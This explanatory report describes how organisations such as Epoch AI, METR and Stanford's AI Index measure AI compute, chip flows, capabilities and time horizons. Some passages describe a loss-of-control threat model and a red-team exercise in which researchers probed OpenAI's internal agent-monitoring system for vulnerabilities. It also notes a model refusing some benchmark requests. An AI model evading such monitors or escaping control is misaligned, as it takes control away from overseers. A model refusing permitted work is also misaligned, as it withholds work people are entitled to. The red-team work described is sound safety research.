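# Tracking AI progress with data, and how the findings guide policy and funding

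## What is tracked, by whom, and to answer which questions?

Tracking AI progress means collecting and publishing data on what goes into AI systems, what they can do, who uses them, and what people expect of them. Several nonprofits, a Stanford University institute, a British government body and at least one commercial firm do this work. Their readers include legislators, philanthropic funders, journalists, investors and researchers, few of whom have access to internal information from the companies that build the systems.

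The systems tracked are mostly large models, such as those behind the ChatGPT and Claude assistants. A developer trains one by running a program over a very large body of text and other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its predictions improve. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at its release, and it soon loses that label. Companies produced over 90% of the notable frontier models of 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

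### Four kinds of evidence

The first AI Index, Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), grouped its figures into activity, or "how much" (conference attendance, venture capital), and performance, or "how good" (how well computers understand images or prove theorems). A third group covered how these trends relate to each other. Nine years later, it is more useful to divide the data into inputs, capabilities, use and beliefs.

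Inputs are the chips, training compute, data and money that developers put into AI. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, keeps a running list of its findings, *Publications*. In a November 2026 entry, it estimated that Anthropic, which develops Claude, spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is a yearly rate of nearly $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at its rival OpenAI.

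Rates like these are easier to compare as doubling times. A quantity that grows exponentially is multiplied by the same factor over equal periods, so it always takes the same time to double. If the yearly factor is g, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln g. Fourfold yearly growth means a doubling time of six months, and threefold growth means about seven and a half months. This small difference compounds, so three years at those rates would multiply Anthropic's spending by 64 and OpenAI's by 27.

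Capabilities are what the finished model can do. Researchers usually measure them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they score models. OSWorld, for instance, tests agents (models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps) on real computer tasks across several operating systems. Stanford HAI's 2026 survey reported that their success rate had risen from 12% to about 66%. A score on one benchmark is a poor guide to performance on other kinds of tasks. The same survey reported that a Google model had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model at reading analog clocks was right only 50.1% of the time.

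Some researchers therefore look for a scale that has meaning outside the test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses human working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks, records how long they take, and estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. That length, called the model's time horizon, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, an OpenAI model of August 2025, on METR's original set of tasks. The figure describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it works alone. The model usually finishes several times faster than the professional.

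Use is tracked through adoption and revenue, and the adoption figures depend heavily on how adoption is defined. Stanford HAI put organizational adoption of AI at 88% and reported that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) had reached about 53% of the population within three years. Deployment of AI agents remained in single digits across nearly all business functions. A company where one department drafts letters with a chatbot and a company that hands whole workflows to agents both count towards the 88%. Adoption also varies widely between countries. It is 64% of people in the United Arab Emirates and 28.3% in the United States, which ranks 24th despite having more data centers than any other country.

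Surveys and forecasts record beliefs, meaning what people expect. Stanford HAI compared experts with the American public and found that 73% of the experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on how people do their jobs. These figures are good evidence of what the two groups think, but much weaker evidence of what will happen to jobs. Among these beliefs, funders and governments ask most about AI timelines, which are probability estimates of when a stated level of AI will arrive. A timeline might give a 10% chance by one date and a 50% chance by a later one. The level is often transformative AI, which Epoch AI's founding announcement defined as AI that could affect society as much as the industrial revolution did.

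The four kinds can lead to different conclusions about the same models. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a selection of real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Two of the six were then at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates a single score for each model from results on many benchmarks. One organisation's workload is a narrow test, but the result is a reason not to treat a high capability score as a forecast of use.

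### What people want to know

Measuring how fast AI is improving requires capability scores from many dates on one scale, but models tend to improve beyond what the scale can measure reliably. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Benchmarks have a similar problem, which researchers call saturation, in which the best models all score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them.

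A related question is how much of the improvement comes from using more compute and how much from algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Both can raise capability scores, so separating them requires a record of inputs. The split matters to anyone who hopes to slow, speed up or anticipate the technology. Whoever controls chips has more influence over the pace if most of the gain comes from compute than if most of it comes from better methods.

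The same records help identify what could stop progress. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip. According to Stanford HAI, the power capacity of AI data centers has risen to 29.6 gigawatts, comparable to New York state's peak demand. Chips, electricity and training data could each become a bottleneck, but none of these figures shows that a limit is near.

How far the United States leads China in AI depends heavily on what is measured. The two countries were almost level on scores, with Anthropic's top model leading by 2.7% as of March 2026, but far apart on inputs. Stanford HAI counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, though it warned that private figures probably understate Chinese spending because government guidance funds also pay for AI. In an estimate published in November 2026, Epoch AI put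 the computing capacity of Huawei's AI data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. There are several possible reasons why the scores are so much closer than the inputs, and more of the same scores would not show which is right. Chinese developers may get more out of each chip, American companies may use much of their compute to serve customers, or the benchmarks may have become too easy to show a gap that exists.

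The last question is how much warning people will have before a given capability arrives. AI Impacts, the oldest of the projects described below, lists it among its founding questions, and it is close to being METR's reason for existing. METR thinks that AI systems will probably eventually match people at most of the things people do, and that people could then lose control of them without anyone intending it, because decision-makers fail to see the danger or see it and fail to coordinate. Events might also move too fast for a response once the danger is obvious, so the evidence has to come early. METR used to list finding new cybersecurity exploits and fixes among the things AI would be able to do at some point, but it has since removed that item because AI systems can now do it.

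### The producers

According to AI Impacts, Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded the project in 2014, and it is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. Each of its pages covers one issue or body of evidence, sets out what is known, and is open to revision when people disagree. The intended readers are researchers, philanthropists who fund AI research, and policy-makers whose decisions may depend on what they expect of AI. AI Impacts said the project was needed because public discussion of these matters was highly fragmented and of limited credibility.

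Three years later, a team led by Stanford University started the AI Index as part of the One Hundred Year Study on AI. The launch was reported by MIT IDE, a research initiative whose director sat on the steering committee. The Index mainly compiles data from other sources. Its ninth edition, published in April 2026, covers topics from research and development to public opinion and credits data to GitHub, LinkedIn, McKinsey and Epoch AI, among others. A figure that appears in both the Index and Epoch's own work may therefore come from a single count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index* lists its audience as policymakers, researchers, journalists, executives and the general public.

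Epoch AI, which began in 2022 with a founding team of seven, collects more of the primary data. It started by curating data on AI models and now runs what Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) calls an open-source intelligence program, which tracks models, hardware and supercomputers. It also builds benchmarks, tests models and publishes forecasts. According to Epoch AI's *For press*, its audience is policymakers, researchers and the public, and it advocates no specific policy.

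METR has the narrower purpose of understanding whether the developers of the most advanced agents are on track to lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and took its present name when it became independent, in December 2023 according to METR's *Updates*. It measures time horizons, investigates incidents and reviews developers' own risk reports. It publishes for the public, governments and companies.

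The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. It tests advanced models, primarily to inform the government. The institute also influences other people's work. It wrote Inspect, free software for running evaluations that METR (2026) describes as widely adopted, and it is a partner and funder of METR.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks specialists, and generalists with good forecasting records, to assign probabilities to events that can be checked later, so that a forecast about AI can be publicly shown to be wrong. Artificial Analysis is a company that benchmarks commercially available models, largely for customers choosing between them. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, names it and the AI Index among the organisations most like Epoch, though he thinks none of them does quite the same job.

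### Why outsiders do the counting

A lot of effort goes into estimating numbers that somebody already knows, such as what Anthropic spent on compute last quarter. Sevilla, of Epoch AI, writes that by default most of what there is to know about AI will be held by a few individuals who work closely on the technology. Policymakers, journalists, other industries and academic researchers get a limited and late view, yet many of them will make decisions about investment and regulation whether or not they have good data. Epoch AI therefore argues for an organisation that gathers the facts and publishes them.

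The first premise is well supported, and the gap has grown. When it began, the AI Index warned that without data "we are essentially 'flying blind'" in conversations and decisions about AI (quoted in Gray, 2017, for the World Economic Forum). The problem then was that nobody had assembled the figures. By 2026 Stanford HAI was reporting that developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts, and that the most capable systems are the least transparent. Much of the information that is published comes from organisations with a stake in the technology's success, and independent tests do not always confirm it. Outsiders therefore need to fill in the missing information and check what companies publish.

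How far they can succeed is less clear. Outsiders are late as well, since a time-horizon evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks. METR does not promise to cover every important model, and its chart has lacked figures for releases as prominent as GPT-5.5. Outsiders also need the cooperation of the companies they study, which give METR free access to their models. That cooperation is sometimes extensive. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities that public data could not have revealed. But a company can decline the next request, and outsiders can then still make estimates from public traces.

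Publishing a number is only the first step in informing policy. For example, a law might set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model's developer has legal duties. Researchers measure the training compute of existing models, estimate the trend, and use it to forecast how many developers will cross the threshold in later years. Epoch's director describes similar work his staff might do, such as estimating how many developers a threshold would affect and pointing out that it must rise if the law is to stay narrow. A legislature then decides where to set the threshold. Whether the duties fall on the models that can do harm, and whether they prevent that harm, are separate questions.

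Measurements are used to find trends, trends to make forecasts, and forecasts to inform decisions, which then affect outcomes. An error at one step passes to the next, and even excellent data can lead to a bad law or no law at all. On the last step, Sevilla says he and his colleagues at Epoch AI believe that people who collectively know more about AI will make better decisions on average. He adds that he will not agree with every decision their work informs.

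## How are the inputs to AI measured when companies do not publish them?

Meta published nearly everything an outsider needs to work out the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024. Most developers of frontier models now publish much less, so researchers have to fill the gaps with assumptions. Llama 3.1 405B is a useful example of how methods for estimating compute perform when they need few assumptions.

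### Counting operations and counting chip-hours

One method counts the operations that the training requires. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it multiplies numbers by its parameters and adds up the results, at a cost of about two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, therefore gives this rule for language models:

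training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that the largest model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reports the same total, but it probably used the same formula, so the match is only weak evidence that the estimate is correct.

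The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the training itself. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Meta's documentation lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model, or 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, all on NVIDIA H100 chips. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 41% utilisation in the main stage of training, which ran on 16,384 chips. The estimate is therefore (1.11 × 10¹¹) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.41, or about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

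The hardware figure is 19% higher, partly because the factor of six leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the passage. Under the layer-by-layer formulas in Epoch AI's guide, attention adds about 8% for a model of Llama's shape processing passages of 8,192 tokens, which raises the first estimate to 4.1 × 10²⁵. Meta does not break down the chip-hours, but the rest of the gap may come from a later stage with passages of up to 131,072 tokens, from the work that turned the raw model into an assistant, or from computation lost to hardware failures.

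Without Meta's figure for utilisation, an outsider would have to assume one. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, who set out both methods in an early guide, recommended 30% for large language models. Epoch AI now considers 30% to 50% typical of large training runs. Those values give between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama, a range that includes the estimate from counting operations. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because that avoids assuming a utilisation rate. An error of this size hardly matters on a chart where the models' training compute differs by factors of a thousand.

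Training compute is harder to estimate when developers leave out more details. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers reported a week of training on one chip but not the number format, which alone could change the estimate fourfold. Many newer models also use only some of their parameters for each token. The formula for these models uses the number of active parameters, but a developer may publish only the total or neither figure.

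If a developer publishes almost nothing, researchers can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each of many benchmarks, they fit a curve of score against compute using models whose training compute is known, then find the compute at which a typical model would have achieved the new model's score. This assumes that the developer's methods are about as efficient as everyone else's. Using such estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores would be circular, so Epoch AI labels them and advises leaving them out of such studies.

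The database sorts its estimates into three grades, each with a 90% confidence range. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 is graded speculative because its estimate relies on second-hand reports of the chips and the training time. The top of the speculative range is nearly a thousand times the bottom, which is too wide to show whether a model is above or below a legal compute threshold.

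### From single models to a growth rate

A quantity that grows exponentially follows a straight line when its logarithm is plotted against time. Researchers therefore fit

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × release date

and read the growth off the slope b. Each year multiplies compute by 10ᵇ, and the doubling time in years is 0.301 / b. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, puts the slope at 0.7 for frontier language models since 2020. That is fivefold growth a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

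Random errors in the estimates for individual models largely cancel out when a growth trend is fitted to many models, but errors that drift in one direction distort the trend. Suppose growing secrecy led researchers to underestimate each year's models a little more than the last, until the newest estimates were too low by a factor of three after six years. True growth of sixfold a year would then look like fivefold. Published uncertainty intervals may not reflect this error, because they are usually based on how widely the points scatter around the trend, and a steady drift need not increase that scatter.

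The estimated growth rate also depends on which models are counted. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that training compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1 times a year since 2010. A model can be notable because it is widely cited or used, even if it is not especially large. The fivefold figure covers a later period and only language models that were among the five with the most training compute. Over six years, fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by about 15,600, and 4.1-fold growth by about 4,800. Both rates are valid, but the fivefold rate is the better measure of how quickly the largest training runs are growing.

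The broader trend has been stable. In 2022, Epoch AI's founders estimated that training compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months since. Growth of 4.1 times a year is equivalent to doubling every 5.9 months.

Developers have reached these totals by using more chips, using better chips and training for longer. Epoch AI checked this by estimating the trend in each of the three separately and multiplying them together, and the result did not differ significantly from the growth measured directly. Utilisation also seems to have risen slightly, but only 22 models had an estimate of it. Training time has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which also sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. Longer training, which accounts for about a third of the total growth since 2018, may therefore stop adding to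 growth before the other sources do.

GPT-5 makes the series harder to interpret. It came out six months after OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and was more capable, yet Epoch AI thinks it probably used less training compute. Most of the compute for a model like Llama goes into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. For GPT-5, OpenAI seems to have got more from a smaller pre-trained model by using more compute for post-training, the later stage that improves particular skills such as reasoning.

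If a chart includes every developer's flagship, a model like GPT-5 lowers the trend line. A chart of only the five largest training runs may leave such a model out, so the line keeps rising even though one of the year's best models is missing. The fivefold trend therefore describes only the largest training runs, which may no longer produce the most capable models. The count also excludes the compute a model uses to answer, which is large for models that reason at length first.

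The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 13 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs of late 2026 would use more than eight times as much as Grok 4, but outsiders cannot confirm that from parameter and token counts because companies do not publish them.

### Data centers and chip sales

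A data center large enough to train a frontier model is hard to keep secret, because it is visible from space and its owner needs permits to build it and connect it to the grid. Satellite images show the cooling equipment, and the amount of heat it can remove limits how much electricity the chips can use. Permits for generators and power lines give a second figure for the power.

To estimate how many chips a site can run from its power capacity, researchers need to know how much power each chip draws. They can do this by reversing the formula Epoch AI uses to estimate the power behind a training run. An H100 draws 700 watts. The rest of the server raises that by a factor of 1.82, and cooling and other overheads raise it by a further factor of 1.08, for a total of about 1,380 watts. A one-gigawatt site could thus run about 730,000 H100s. The largest sites are only now approaching a gigawatt,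 yet Epoch AI credits the largest known one, Colossus 2, with the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, because newer chips do more computation per watt. A researcher who got the power right but the type of chip wrong could easily misjudge a site's computing capacity by a factor of two.

By such estimates, the largest site in August 2024 was Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, with a capacity of 80,000 H100-equivalents. The capacity of the largest site has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. A site's capacity is an upper limit on what a developer could use there for training, and much of it may be used to serve customers instead.

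Researchers estimate the world's total AI computing capacity from chip sellers' revenue. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes estimates for NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei based on earnings reports, company statements, analysts' work and press coverage. In outline, researchers divide a seller's AI chip revenue by the average price to get the number of chips, then use the known speed of each model to convert that number into computing capacity. At launch, the explorer's estimate of the world total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Revenue is a solid starting point because public companies have to report it accurately. The mix of chip models and their prices are much less certain, and Google keeps many of its chips for its own use.

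The mix of chip types can matter as much as the number of chips. Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but the computing capacity it shipped doubled because more of the chips were of a faster type. Measuring capacity in H100-equivalents compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, which is a poor guide to how fast they can run AI agents. Epoch AI's index of the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

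In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that additions of AI computing capacity were doubling about every nine months. Since 2024, the chips sold each quarter have had about 2.5 times the combined computing power of those sold a year earlier. In 2023 the figure was about six times, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the success of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant evidence of it. The data also end in a lull between chip generations, since NVIDIA had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

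The 2.5-fold annual growth rate is for new capacity, not total capacity. Epoch AI has estimated that total capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022 and tripled in 2025. The surge of 2023 still raises both figures. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will eventually slow to the same rate.

Both grow more slowly than the largest training runs. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and new capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of new capacity doubles each year. This can continue for a while because the leading developers are getting a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Sales figures cannot show how the chips are used, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) started a separate set of estimates of how much compute five leading developers use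 for research, training and serving customers.

### Smuggled chips

Sellers' accounts do not list the chips that reach China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and about 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggling would have supplied most of China's capacity.

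Every smuggled chip must leave the legal supply chain and reach a user in China, and Epoch AI estimated both flows. For the first, it added up the quantities alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of that total comes from two cases, one against employees of the server maker Supermicro and one involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of about 530,000.

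The estimate of diverted chips depends most on the detection rate, which is largely a guess. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80% (a note in the same report lists 60% as the upper end). It based the quarter partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Catching a smuggler also exposes earlier shipments, which is a reason to assume a higher detection rate than for drugs.

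Epoch AI estimated the second flow by multiplying the number of sellers in the Chinese gray market by the number of chips each sells in a year. It assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips each, and added an allowance for buyers who deal with smugglers directly. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips.

The combined range is narrower than either of the two original ranges because Epoch AI averaged random draws from both. Averaging reduces uncertainty when the errors are independent, but some of the same cases and news reports feed both estimates, so their errors are only partly independent and the true range is probably wider. The agreement with earlier work is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the estimates are not fully independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had estimated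 about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. The publication ChinaTalk started from that figure and estimated about 450,000 H100-equivalents in total, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its resale model from CNAS.

Customs records provide more independent evidence. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia from April 2024 to June 2025, at prices typical of AI servers. Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the gap as consistent with smuggling but not proof of it. Two countries' records of the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, though a sixfold difference is large.

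Direct evidence is solid but covers far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found contracts in which Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips between July 2025 and January 2026. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' stock claims implied about 100,000 H100s, a figure CNAS called likely unreliable. Together, the evidence makes it very likely that smuggling is large enough to matter to China's AI industry, but does not show whether it is the main source of chips there or a secondary one.

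### Algorithmic progress and falling prices

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly. Researchers usually estimate it by assuming that performance depends on

log₁₀(training compute) + c × release date

and finding the c that fits the data best. If c is 0.5, a year of better methods is worth as much as multiplying compute by 10⁰·⁵, or about 3.2. A developer could then match a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP with about 3 × 10²⁴ a year later.

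The main difficulty is that newer models are usually larger and trained with more compute, so an improvement can be attributed to either compute or methods with an almost equally good fit to the data. The most informative models are the exceptions, such as small models from recent years, but fewer of these have reliable compute estimates.

Published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls run from about 3 times to about 60 times a year, largely because they measure performance differently. The low figure is Epoch AI's estimate for language models released up to 2023, based on how well they predict text. The highest rates come from comparing the compute used by the first model to reach a benchmark score with the least that later models needed to match it. The later developers knew the score was possible and could train on text written by stronger models,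 advantages the first developer lacked. Post-training and better data can also raise a benchmark score much more than they improve the prediction of ordinary text.

Errors in the compute estimates widen the range further. If a rate comes from comparing two models a year apart, a threefold error in the compute estimate for one of them can change the result from 20 times a year to 60 or 7. Some methods also help large models more than small ones, so the rate depends on the size of the models compared.

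How much of the progress seems to come from compute depends on the rate at which methods are assumed to improve. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, compute accounts for about 60% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. If methods improve 60-fold, compute accounts for less than 30%. The second calculation is misleading because it combines the growth of the largest training runs with the speed at which other developers catch up. The threefold rate suits this comparison better, but it describes the period before developers started training models to reason at length, and progress may have been faster since.

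The price of using AI is easier to observe. Stewart reports a calculation by Epoch AI's David Roodman and Luke Emberson that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, or about 13-fold a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08). By their comparison, it has fallen four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the cost of lithium batteries.

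Cheaper hardware explains little of this, since Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought only about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Smaller models, better software for running them and lower profit margins would account for the remaining factor of almost nine a year. The price also doesn't measure algorithmic progress, because a developer can make a model cheaper to use by using more compute to train it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, for example, Meta trained the smaller Llama 3 models for much longer than was optimal for their training budget, and they performed better than other models that cost the same to run.

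## How are the capabilities of AI models compared over time?

Researchers have to test a finished model to find out what it can do, because spending and chip counts don't show this. But the tests soon become too easy. One example is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI. When Tier 4, its hardest level, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

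The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected set, with 43 problems in Tier 4, to fix errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even a perfect model loses points when the answer key is wrong. If 42% of the old Tier 4 problems had errors, and each error made a problem unsolvable, the highest possible score would have been about 58%, so the correction explains only part of the rise.

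Tier 4 distinguished the best models from one another for about 14 months. Nearly every model from 2023 would have scored close to zero on it, and the tests that distinguished those older models are now too easy to distinguish current ones. Tracking progress over several years therefore requires combining many benchmarks or using a measure with no maximum score.

### One scale from many benchmarks

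Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* presents the ECI as a way to follow capabilities over longer periods by joining nearly 40 benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point.

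Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one 150, both with a slope of 0.1. Model A took only the easy test and scored 73%. Model B took only the hard test and scored 40%. Turning the formula round gives

capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

which puts A at about 130 + 10 = 140 and B at about 150 − 4 = 146. B is the more capable model despite its lower score. The formula also predicts the results of the tests they skipped, about 83% for B on the easy one and 27% for A on the hard one.

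Comparing the difficulties of the two benchmarks requires models tested on both. If a third model scored 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, the benchmarks' difficulties must be 20 points apart, given those slopes. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the whole table of results. It uses no information about release dates or training compute, so a chart of ECI against compute avoids the circularity that arises when compute is estimated from benchmark scores.

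The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model that scores 174 is ahead of GPT-5 by 1.2 times the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. How much a ten-point gain raises a test score depends on the test. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points on WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

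In November 2026 Epoch AI changed its statistical method to give probabilities for comparisons between models. Stewart reports a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities account for noise in the scores, but they depend on the formula being right and the choice of benchmarks being fair. The index also still depends on a supply of hard tests, because Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Scores near either end give little information about capability.

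The highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 169 in September 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 on 9 November. The highest score therefore rose 24 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and another 24 in the next 15 months. The older scores predate the change of method, which moved scores by only about one point on average.

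Using data to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the top score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. The new rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about eight. A later estimate, using data to September 2026, was 14 points a year since September 2024. The evidence for a speed-up in 2024 is fairly good, and the timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models. The evidence for another speed-up in 2026 is weaker. If the top score had risen by 14 points a year from GPT-5's score, it would have been about 168 in November. Fable 5.2 scored about six points more than that, though Stewart warns that it is "just one data point".

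METR found evidence of a recent speed-up during an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the ECI that includes unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes METR's estimate that these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including the unreleased models matters a great deal because, as Zvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace.

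METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A developer that is catching up can also speed up more than the frontier does.

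A single number also hides differences between skills. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an outside reconstruction, replaces the single capability value with four and adds human reference groups. It estimates that models are above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On fluid intelligence, meaning reasoning about unfamiliar problems, they have probably passed average people but not experts. Four of its ten runs settled on a different solution, which moved the projected dates for overtaking people by months to years. The evidence that models' skills are uneven is much stronger than the evidence for any of those dates.

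A score reported for one model can include answers from another. Claude Fable 5 refuses some requests, and an evaluator can either have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer them or count each refusal as a failure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis found the older model took over on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. Counting refusals as failures measures what a customer gets from the model, but it can understate what the model can do.

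### Task length in human working time

METR's time horizon has no upper limit and is easier to interpret than an ECI point. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using two existing collections of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, and 66 new, shorter tasks.

METR asks its paid professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts as the length of the task. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results:

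probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × log₂(horizon / task length)))

This has the same form as the ECI formula, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's finding that the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon, which makes k about 0.6. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

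Time horizons are averages over tasks that differ a lot. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which kind of task they have can often predict the outcome much better than they could from the time horizon alone.

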